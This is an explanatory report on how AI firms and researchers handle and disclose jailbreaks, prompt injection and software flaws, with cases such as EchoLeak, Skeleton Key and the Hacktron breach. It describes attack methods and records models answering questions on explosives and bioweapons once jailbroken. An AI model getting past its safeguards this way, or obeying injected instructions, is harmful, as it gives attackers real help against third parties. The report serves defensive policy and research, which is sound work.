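# How AI companies and researchers disclose jailbreaks and security flaws in AI systems

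## What is a jailbreak, and how are software flaws normally disclosed?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards and obtain help its developer wanted it to withhold. Jailbreaks mostly target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The withheld help ranges from sexual content to assistance with weapons or breaking into computer networks. Some writers call a jailbreak a "bypass". Academics, hobbyists, government testers and staff at other technology companies all find jailbreaks, and each has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when.

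The security industry settled years ago on a way to disclose ordinary software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the software's maker gets time to fix it, and then one or both of them publish. AI companies have adopted the terms of this practice and many of its procedures. How well it suits jailbreaks depends on what a jailbreak compromises.

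### The layers of safeguards

A language model learns from huge quantities of text, including dangerous material, and without further work it would answer a question about explosives much as it answers one about bread. Developers therefore add safeguards in layers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses safety training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice about a model with strong hacking abilities, describes nearly the same arrangement. Engineers call this layering defence in depth. They expect every layer to fail sometimes and hope that the layers rarely fail together.

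The first layer of defense is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. A jailbreak defeats this layer by wrapping the forbidden request in other text that tricks the model into answering, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Early chatbots were trivial to fool this way. Training has improved since, but some jailbreaks still get through. In its own tests with cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers have to catch the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

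Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's output, and block anything that looks dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic explained at the launch that when a classifier is triggered, an older, weaker model answers instead and the user is notified. A jailbreak now has to use the same words to get past both the model and the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a further precaution, a "safety margin", in which the company sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing harmful. The margin also causes more legitimate users' requests to be refused.

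AI companies limit who may use certain abilities. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5 to a small group of vetted defenders under a second name, Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards. OpenAI at first gave only selected testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and it makes the model refuse more when an account looks risky. A jailbreak weakens these limits by giving a member of the public some of what the company meant to reserve for vetted users, through the public model and without breaking into the restricted service.

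Monitoring detects a jailbreak only after the model has answered. The company can't undo that, but it can close the account or retrain a classifier. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread across many requests. It thinks preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the worst ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves many requests in the logs, but one who gets a finished technique from someone else may need only one.

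Developers hire or invite people to attack the safeguards so they can find the gaps before real attackers do. This is called red teaming, and developers report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, also test models before release.

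Most of these layers depend on the model running on the developer's own computers. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose: system safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting it to behave harmfully, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. UK AISI considers all three kinds of safeguard "largely infeasible" for such models. They can still have refusal training, but a user can undo it with further training.

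### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them with a single technique. "Do Anything Now", a prompt that circulated soon after ChatGPT's launch, was universal. According to CNAS, users could add it to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary, which matters when a company announces that testers found none. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* used the term for a method that unblocks a wide range of abilities within one subject, hacking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at UK AISI, Xander Davies (2025) emphasized reliability. He defined a universal jailbreak as a recipe that keeps yielding accurate help throughout a harmful project of many exchanges,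 which is very different from getting a model to say something toxic once.

How hard a model is to jailbreak depends as much on the subject of the request as on the technique. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful topics, because the developer had focused on preventing biological misuse. A system card reporting strong results and a social media screenshot of a jailbreak can therefore both be accurate for the same model.

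People dispute whether the least serious findings are jailbreaks at all. Anthropic classes a jailbreak as minor if it gets past a classifier but stays inside the safety margin, and so unlocks little or nothing dangerous. Its cyber safeguards don't cover techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, because Anthropic publishes those instructions itself. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting, and Anthropic answered that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Much of the argument in such cases is about uplift, meaning what the jailbroken model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the tools already available, and even a genuine jailbreak can offer almost none.

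### Prompt injection and ordinary software flaws

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to read and answer its email. An employee who words a request so that the assistant writes malicious software, against its developer's rules, has jailbroken it. If a stranger sends the company an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant forward confidential messages, that is prompt injection. A bug in the assistant's login page that lets outsiders in without a password is an ordinary software flaw that doesn't involve the AI model.

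In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's rules, and any harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. UK AISI describes the danger of prompt injection as attackers using data they control to take over the actions or goals of an otherwise benign system. An attacker can combine the two methods, but reports on them often go to different staff and fall under different rules.

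Ordinary software flaws occur throughout the code around a model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites catalogued vulnerabilities in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, programming libraries on which much AI software depends. Among security specialists, the settled definition of a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The login bug fits this definition, but a jailbreak fits it poorly because it need not expose anyone's data, change the model or interrupt the service. To cover the whole field, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "flaw" for any condition that lets someone violate a policy on a system's safety or security, and reserves "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

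### How coordinated disclosure arose

The norm came out of a long dispute over ordinary software flaws. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. In its early years it passed reports on to vendors, the companies that make the software, and withheld the details until a fix was ready. Many researchers lost patience because vendors had little reason to hurry over a flaw that nobody outside knew about, and some vendors ignored reports or responded with legal threats. From 1993, researchers posted full details of flaws, sometimes with working attack code, to a public mailing list called Bugtraq. Supporters of full disclosure argued that criminals might already know of a flaw, that users could at least switch off the vulnerable program, and that embarrassment made vendors act. Vendors replied that publishing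 a flaw before it was fixed helped attackers who would never have found it themselves.

Both arguments persist. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), accepts that users deserve to know about flaws in the products they depend on, but warns that news of a flaw without a remedy can give attackers the advantage. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after a report, whether or not the vendor had a fix. Each side gave up what it had wanted most, but vendors gained warning and time, and researchers gained public credit and a date after which nobody could suppress their findings. CERT/CC still calls disclosure a "wicked problem" with no best formula.

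### The process, step by step

The fullest recent official description is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. An invented case shows how its advice works in practice. Tarn Software sells a program that firms install on their own servers so employees can question a chatbot about internal documents. On March 2 a researcher, testing with her own accounts, finds that the program never checks whether the person asking for a document has permission to read it.

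She reports the flaw privately the same day, through the address on Tarn's website. Her report has a summary, the smallest demonstration that proves the flaw exists, and an estimate of the damage an attacker could do. She doesn't open any real customer's files, because good practice is for testers to do only the minimum needed to confirm a flaw. Tarn acknowledges the report on March 4. CISA and its partners suggest acknowledging reports within two to three business days. They also suggest receiving reports through a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or leak it by accident.

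By March 9 Tarn's engineers have reproduced the flaw in the current version and two older ones. Reproducing reported flaws filters out mistaken reports and duplicates, and it lets the company judge how urgent the problem is. Tarn and the researcher then agree on an embargo, a period during which both keep the flaw secret, until June 1. The length is negotiable. Complicated flaws take longer to fix, but the longer the embargo lasts, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw, and every extra person who knows about it makes a leak more likely. If Tarn had seen signs in April that criminals were already using the flaw, the normal response would have been to publish sooner.

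On April 20, Tarn sends the researcher a draft fix to test. It protects the documents, but she finds the same missing check in the program's search function. Repeated flaws like this are common enough that CISA and its partners tell vendors to look for others of the same class while fixing the reported one. Tarn fixes both. The work finishes early, so the two sides move publication forward. Tarn releases the update and an advisory on May 12, ten weeks after the report.

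The advisory is public, and anyone can read it without paying or logging in. It describes the flaw and its cause, lists the affected versions, gives a severity score, states whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and explains what customers should do. It also credits the researcher, who has agreed to be named. CISA and its partners advise against fixing flaws silently in routine updates, as Tarn could have done, because customers are far less likely to install an update if they don't know it fixes a security flaw.

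Servers remain at risk after a flaw is published, because each customer still has to install the update, and attackers can study the fix or advisory to work out how to exploit those without it. With coordination, defenders already have a fix available when the flaw becomes public.

### Who does what

If Tarn had ignored the researcher, she could have gone to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. A coordinator finds the right contact, checks the report, mediates disputes over timing and can publish its own advisory. It helps most when a flaw is in a component that many vendors use, because all of them need a fix before the flaw becomes public. The US government offers the same service through CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, which starts by analyzing each new report and comparing it with earlier ones.

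CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue of software flaws. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, manages the catalogue, which dates from 1999. Each entry gets a unique number, so that Tarn, its customers and the makers of security tools can be sure they mean the same flaw. Many vendors are authorised to issue numbers for their own products, and Cattell and colleagues describe MITRE as a last resort in disputes. A CVE number doesn't indicate how serious a flaw is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates severity from 0 to 10 according to how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much technical damage would follow. Tarn's flaw might score about 7, since any employee with a login could read everything, but the score alone doesn't determine how soon a particular customer should act. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent, though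 Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related ones, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in July 2026.

A vulnerability disclosure programme is the official channel through which Tarn took the report. Its published policy sets out where researchers should write, what they may test and how long a fix should take. In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, CISA warned federal agencies that without such a channel, people who want to help may fall back on their own social networks to find someone to tell. Longpre and colleagues found a similar problem in AI. Even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and the paper connects this with the many jailbreaks that end up on social media. A bug bounty programme also pays researchers for the flaws they report. Some companies run their own, and others use outside platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

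Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its policy. The promise matters because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, can apply even to researchers who meant no harm. In sample wording from CISA and its partners, the company treats such research as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. The promise binds only the company that makes it. If a third party sues the researcher, the company can only state publicly that it had authorised the work.

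Some programmes require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal findings without permission. CISA and its partners tell vendors to avoid blanket NDAs and to check that any outside bounty platform does not impose them. Unlike an embargo, which ends on a date that both sides know, an NDA may let the vendor withhold permission indefinitely, which is the problem that started the disclosure dispute of the 1990s.

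## Why do software flaws in AI products get fixes and advisories while jailbreaks usually do not?

AI companies run websites, login systems and databases like other technology firms, and they handle flaws in these much as the fictional Tarn Software did. Between April 2023 and March 2026, OpenAI rewarded outsiders for finding 409 security flaws in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The same bounty programme did not accept jailbreaks. OpenAI said in the programme's 2024 terms that problems with a model's safety are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Two recent cases show how companies handle the flaws they do accept, although these flaws were not entirely discrete either.

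### A flaw in OpenAI's own systems

In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They started from OpenAI's help forum, which runs on a program called Discourse, and combined a mistake in OpenAI's login system with a flaw in how the forum handled uploaded images. The accounts gave them access to OpenAI's internal code. To prove this without reading anything confidential, they used one account to propose a harmless change to the code, then stopped testing. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (the researchers' online names), gives the dates.

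| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 UTC | Hacktron takes control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | Hacktron reports to OpenAI through Bugcrowd |
| 25 July, 15:30 | Hacktron, having shown that it can reach internal code, stops testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix on its side |
| 25 July | Hacktron reports the forum flaw to Discourse |
| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready |
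| 28 July | Discourse publishes an advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays a bounty of $6,500 |
| 13 September | Hacktron publishes its account |

OpenAI fixed its part in about 14 hours, and the full details became public 50 days after the report. OpenAI acted even though its bounty rules excluded testing on the forum, and it later said the bounty was only for the flaw on its own side. Discourse's advisory mattered because anyone who ran the software on their own server had to rebuild it to be safe.

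The case also shows how a silent fix can leave other products vulnerable. The image flaw was in libheif, a library that many other products use. Its developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier without recording the change as a security fix, and nobody had carried the fix over to the version Discourse relied on.

### A prompt injection with a CVE number

In January 2025 Aim Security, a start-up, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. An outsider could extract a company's private data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the fix in June, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being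 hacked*. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, considered five months very slow for such a flaw, and thought part of the delay came from its novelty, because it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete.

Microsoft reserved a CVE number in April and published the entry on 11 June, the day Aim publicly disclosed the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record, lists no known exploitation and gives two severity scores. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, counting the loss of confidential data, some harm to the data's integrity and effects beyond Copilot itself. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it counted only the loss of confidential data.

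EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, received a CVE entry even though Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft disclosed the flaw purely for transparency, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues described CVE entries for hosted services as rare. Users of such services cannot see which version they are using, and nobody can reproduce the problem after a fix. EchoLeak's entry weakens the argument that flaws in a chatbot on a company's own servers do not belong in the CVE catalogue.

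Microsoft's fix also left the underlying weakness in place. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, recognised EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Gruss traced these attacks to a basic design flaw in AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted data together, and expected that a lasting fix would require a redesign. Microsoft could still block the routes that Aim had found, and the industry accepted that as a fix.

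### Jailbreaks that work only some of the time

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Ten of the fourteen vendors that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, compared with three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks. Vendors that excluded an AI-specific problem most often said that it had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said such problems were not reproducible, four said the risk was low, and two said a patch was impossible.

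The objection about reproducibility also applies to some conventional bugs that vendors fix, such as those an attacker can trigger only when two operations happen to overlap. Jailbreaks can be hard to reproduce because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. OpenAI (2026) allows for this randomness in a newer bounty for safety problems, which accepts prompt injections that work at least 50% of the time.

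That threshold is stricter than it looks, because attackers can try again. If each try independently has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 30% of the time therefore has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). At a 1% success rate, an attacker needs about 69 tries for a 50% chance of at least one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 90 tries raise that chance to about 60%.

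The same team tried simply repeating harmful requests, without a jailbreak, on Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. The model answered none of the 50 requests when the team sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50. This result probably overstates the danger, because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

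Models refuse some requests more reliably than others, which is one reason real jailbreak attempts are not independent and don't all have the same odds. Take ten requests with an average success rate of 1% per try. If each has a 1% chance, 69 tries at each will succeed on about five of them. If one has a 10% chance and the other nine have none, 69 tries at each will almost certainly succeed on that one and never on the rest. A long run of failures therefore suggests that a request is one of the hard ones and that the next try will fail too.

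*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method that accounts for this variation. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points. Extrapolating each request's observed rate gave an error of 12 points, mostly because it assumes that a request that has not yet succeeded never will. The researchers also found that one technique was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so the single success rate in a typical jailbreak report is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do.

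People also learn from refusals and change their wording, which can make later tries better. Monitoring makes repeated tries riskier, because an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time will usually leave dozens of refused requests in the logs before one gets through. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations for this reason. An attacker can spread the tries over many accounts, but this takes some money and effort. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can avoid monitoring by running the model on a private machine as often as necessary.

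An attacker also sometimes needs a jailbreak to work repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreaks, proposes counting a technique as successful only if every try works. A technique that works 90% of the time would get through ten steps in a row only 35% of the time, unless the attacker could repeat the failed steps. Davies's definition of a universal jailbreak requires the same kind of reliability.

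Chance also makes it harder for a company to confirm that a fix worked. If a jailbreak used to succeed 1% of the time, 69 failures in a row are weak evidence of a fix, because the same thing would happen half the time if the flaw were still there. It takes about 300 straight failures to reduce that probability to 5%. A company can automate 300 tests, though, so unreliability makes jailbreaks more laborious to confirm than most software bugs but doesn't make them a different kind of problem.

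### Techniques that work on several companies' models

A jailbreak found in one company's model may work on a competitor's, so publishing it after the first company's fix could give attackers a method to use elsewhere. But software has had this problem for decades. For example, since the OpenAI report, rootxharsh and colleagues have traced the libheif library to Slack, Meta, GitHub's business product and several popular tools for building websites.

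A shared library has a name, version numbers and maintainers who can write one fix for everybody, and companies can check whether they use it. The same jailbreak may work on two models that have no code in common, so each developer must test its own model and devise its own fix. Longpre and colleagues note that the disclosure system has little precedent for many flaws in models, and that coordination is especially hard when several AI systems share a flaw. This large practical difference is a reason to tell more companies, and perhaps to set a longer embargo, but not to leave jailbreaks out of coordinated disclosure. Aim faced a version of this problem with EchoLeak and published partly in the hope that other vendors with similar weaknesses "will wake up", as Gruss told Goldman.

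### What counts as a fix

When Tarn's engineers added the missing permission check, they could read the new code and see why the attack no longer worked. Developers can rarely be that certain about a fix to a model. Cattell and colleagues observe that a remedy may involve retraining the model, changing its design or redefining its purpose, and that there is no sharp line between a model that someone has exploited and one that nobody has. Google has given a similar reason for having no disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

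Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute Google's claim in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. They argue that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, and that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both have found jailbreaks in leading models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

*Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng, Michael and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, provides experimental support for this. The team took six known jailbreaking techniques and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then made up to 1,000 attempts at writing similar attacks, and the team trained a classifier on the results to screen incoming requests. Averaged over three models, the success rate of the same techniques fell more than 240-fold. The success rate of modified versions that the classifier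 had not seen fell more than 15-fold. Much of the improvement came from the machine-written examples, which cut the share of attacks that got through from about 12% to about 1.3%.

The developer doesn't have to retrain the main model for this, but does need a few examples, a spare classifier and a process for deploying the update. That is closer to an antivirus update than to a long research programme. However, I would not read the 240-fold figure as a forecast.

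Peng and colleagues wrote the modified attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that a real attacker who knew how the defence worked could design around it. The method also depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak and reporting it, and even a fast fix comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

When outsiders report jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces them, adds a countermeasure and tests again. UK AISI still expected further red teaming to find similar methods, according to a summary of the system card by Penligent, a security company. UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, The Decoder reported.

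Jailbreaks do get fixes, often without any public record. These fixes are partial, but so was Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak. Both differ from Tarn's permission check in the evidence that a repair has worked. For a model or a classifier, a company can offer little more than a measured failure rate, which seems to be a difference in kind between learned systems and ordinary code. That difference doesn't separate jailbreaks from prompt injection, and most vendors with a stated position accept reports of prompt injection.

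### Fixes that block harmless requests

Tarn's new check did not hinder honest employees, since none of them needed to read documents they had no permission to see. But a stricter classifier can block requests from people with good reasons for asking. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI concedes that the safeguards also hinder harmless users, who can resend a blocked request to a less capable model.

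Some fixes cause more refusals of harmless requests than others. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, every defence increased these refusals, but the best one did so only slightly. That method may do less well on other requests, because the team trained the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection that it used for the test. Blocking a jailbreak that relies on odd formatting or an elaborate disguise should cause few such refusals, because few ordinary users write that way.

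A jailbreak is much harder to fix when it looks like legitimate work. A security engineer and an attacker may both ask a model to find the weak point in a program, in nearly the same words, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. Some people argued in June 2026 that the jailbreak reported in Claude Fable 5 could not usefully be fixed. Software patches sometimes break things, but vendors can normally repair the side effects later. When the harmful and harmless requests are the same, a better patch won't help, and the company has to answer both, refuse both, or find out more about who is asking.

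### Harm outside the system

Google has also argued, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is true in a narrow sense, which is why jailbreaks fit the standard definition of a vulnerability poorly. But if a jailbroken model's answer helps the user attack a hospital's network, the victims may never have used the product.

Software flaws and jailbreaks differ most clearly in how anyone can confirm them. OpenAI could confirm Hacktron's finding by looking for the proposed change in its own code. To assess a jailbreak, a company must judge whether the answer is accurate and makes it any easier to cause harm, which can take an expert in weapons or hacking. Automated judges can disagree widely. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. A method that only looks for refusal phrases put the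 attacks' success rate at 96%, while an AI judge that looked for specific and convincing answers put it at 2.7%. When the team read 50 of the responses from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

A company can fairly reject a jailbreak report if the finding is uncertain or trivial, but that doesn't justify excluding all jailbreaks, because in the most serious cases experts can show that the model gives real help. A company can also publish an advisory when a jailbreak harms people who aren't its customers. Microsoft published one for EchoLeak even though its customers didn't need to do anything, and a company could likewise announce that it had fixed a serious jailbreak without publishing the prompt.

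Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that classifies flaws by severity and by whether a fix is feasible. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks and weaknesses tied to dangerous hacking or biological abilities as security vulnerabilities if a specific and feasible fix exists. It notifies the developer of these first and generally publishes within 60 days, leaving out details that would mainly help attackers. It classes most other safeguard weaknesses as "behavioral flaws" and decides case by case whether to tell the developer before publishing.

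## What have AI companies said about the risk of jailbreaks, and how has it changed since 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, along with a list of its limitations. The list started with wrong answers that sounded plausible. In the last item, OpenAI (2022) said it had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, but that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". OpenAI also ran a separate filter for unsafe content, and expected it to miss some and to block some harmless material.

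OpenAI did not mention jailbreaks. It asked users to report bad answers, especially harmful ones that could come up in "non-adversarial conditions", when nobody was trying to provoke them. It also listed ChatGPT's sensitivity to small changes in wording. ChatGPT might claim not to know something but answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. OpenAI described this as a problem of accuracy, but it looks more important now because refusals can also depend on wording, and jailbreaks exploit that.

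People soon began sharing role-play prompts such as "Do Anything Now". When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed and that developers had to back up a model's training with monitoring for abuse.

### Who sees the answer

Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's models into its own products, decided whether to treat a jailbreak as a security vulnerability based on whom it affected. Under *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), Microsoft did not treat a manipulated answer as a vulnerability within its scope if only the attacker saw it. If the answer reached other users or influenced decisions about them, Microsoft treated it as a vulnerability and rated it as more severe. People could still report the excluded cases through a product's ordinary feedback channel, as they would any non-security bug.

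Google's argument about the user's "own session" uses the same reasoning and fails in the same way when an answer helps the user harm someone else. Microsoft's announcement made no exception for dangerous information, perhaps because few people in 2023 expected a chatbot to give users much that they couldn't find with a search engine.

Journalists often treated the subject lightly too. In March 2024 Microsoft announced Prompt Shields, filters that business customers could put in front of a model. The Bloomberg story *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff* (Davalos, 2024) described them as a way to make it harder for people to trick chatbots "into doing weird things".

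### Microsoft's guidance of June 2024

On 4 June 2024 Microsoft published longer guidance for companies that build products on AI models. It defined a jailbreak as a technique that can cause a system's guardrails to fail, a definition that covers some prompt injection. One family was the "classic" jailbreak, in which authorised users try to extend their own powers over a system. A second family used instructions hidden in somebody else's email or document.

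Microsoft argued that jailbreaks "should not have an incident severity of their own", because severity depends on what happens next. If a system shows harmful text to one user, the incident is isolated and limited. It is more serious if the system then takes automated actions, or if other people can see the text. Taken literally, this rule ranks bomb-making instructions read by one person below an offensive message read by several.

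Microsoft's guidance also listed possible consequences of a jailbreak, including stolen data, ransomware, usable instructions for crimes, rigged loan decisions, copyright infringement and a system misbehaving in a "newsworthy and screenshot-able way". Microsoft didn't rank these by seriousness.

Microsoft gave firmer practical advice, telling customers to assume that anyone might jailbreak any generative model and to limit the damage a successful attempt could do. It compared a language model to an eager new employee who is overconfident, gullible and willing to bend the rules under pressure. It also told customers to set content filters to the strictest level that suited their product, log and monitor conversations, and test their systems with PyRIT, a free red-teaming toolkit.

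Later that month Microsoft published a case that tested this advice. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reported a universal jailbreak, although it did not use that term. Microsoft had tested the technique in April and May 2024 on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. All seven complied fully with requests on subjects such as explosives, bioweapons, self-harm, racism and graphic sex, adding only a warning. GPT-4, which was not one of the seven, resisted except through a route that most products built on it do not offer to users.

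Microsoft considered the technique capable of defeating all or most of the protections that a developer trains into a model. But it said that an attacker needed legitimate access to the model, and that the jailbreak did not expose other users' data or give the attacker control of the system. Microsoft described a jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

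By that formulation, a jailbreak becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable, even if the technique stays the same. In 2024, Microsoft reported that the models had answered questions about bioweapons, but it did not say whether the answers would have helped anyone make such a weapon.

Microsoft told the affected developers before publishing. It also updated its Copilot assistants and set Prompt Shields to block the technique on the models it managed for customers. It advised customers who built their own systems to filter the model's inputs and outputs, write standing instructions for the model to resist such attempts, and run a separate system that looks for repeated abuse.

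### What Microsoft says now

The tone of Microsoft's statements has varied. In December 2024, a security specialist quoted in a Microsoft feature (2024) said that businesses with sensitive data should focus on security, but could build AI products "with confidence by closing off these attack vectors". That is hard to reconcile with the advice to assume that any model can be jailbroken, unless the confidence comes from limiting the damage. Three months later, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) presented another simple method that worked against most leading AI systems. Microsoft said it published the method to raise awareness and encourage designers to add safeguards, and included it in PyRIT so that others could reproduce it.

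By June 2026 Microsoft had replaced its rule about who sees the answer, and it now assesses harmful content separately from security vulnerabilities. It rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether to investigate it, considering how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system.

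Two of Microsoft's content categories come close to a test of uplift. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, if the answer contains information the public can't readily find. The other, "malicious uses", covers answers that greatly reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm. An answer that only the attacker sees can fall into either category. The same list includes slurs and profanity, so Microsoft has kept the older concern about offensive content and added the newer one about uplift.

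Microsoft's instructions to customers have become more specific, and they leave customers much to decide. The filter that Microsoft once called "Jailbreak risk detection" is now part of Prompt Shields, which also checks documents for hidden instructions. Customers can set it to block suspicious requests, or only flag them and let them through. Microsoft suggests flagging when the filter catches too many harmless requests. Two companies that use the same model can therefore give their users quite different protection.

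Microsoft recommends that customers who receive an alert about a blocked jailbreak keep the filter running, watch for further alerts and separate users' prompts from the databases and websites that the system draws on. The aim is to reduce what the attacker gains if a later attempt succeeds.

Many of these customers now use AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. In *Part 1* of a series on agent security, a Microsoft employee posting as pri2agarwalz (2026) defined a jailbreak as an attempt to make an agent perform actions it should refuse. In the examples, a user persuades an IT support agent to reset an account, or a finance agent to skip an approval. The employee called such abuse "a systems problem, not a model problem" and recommended giving agents only the access they need and monitoring them continuously. A community blog post is weaker evidence of company policy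 than the classification, but this one is consistent with the June 2024 severity rule, under which automated actions make an incident more severe.

### Jailbreaks as a route to biological harm

Anthropic's warnings have focused more on what a jailbroken model could teach or do for someone who wants to cause mass harm. Davies's tests at UK AISI showed that by 2025 developers had already begun to treat some subjects as far more dangerous than others. Anthropic's classifiers at first blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but when Fable 5 launched in June 2026 they blocked almost everything to do with biology.

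Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's assessments showed the model could provide "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic had reported one test of this kind of ability at the launch. Without special training for the task, the underlying model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Scientists need such predictions to design gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

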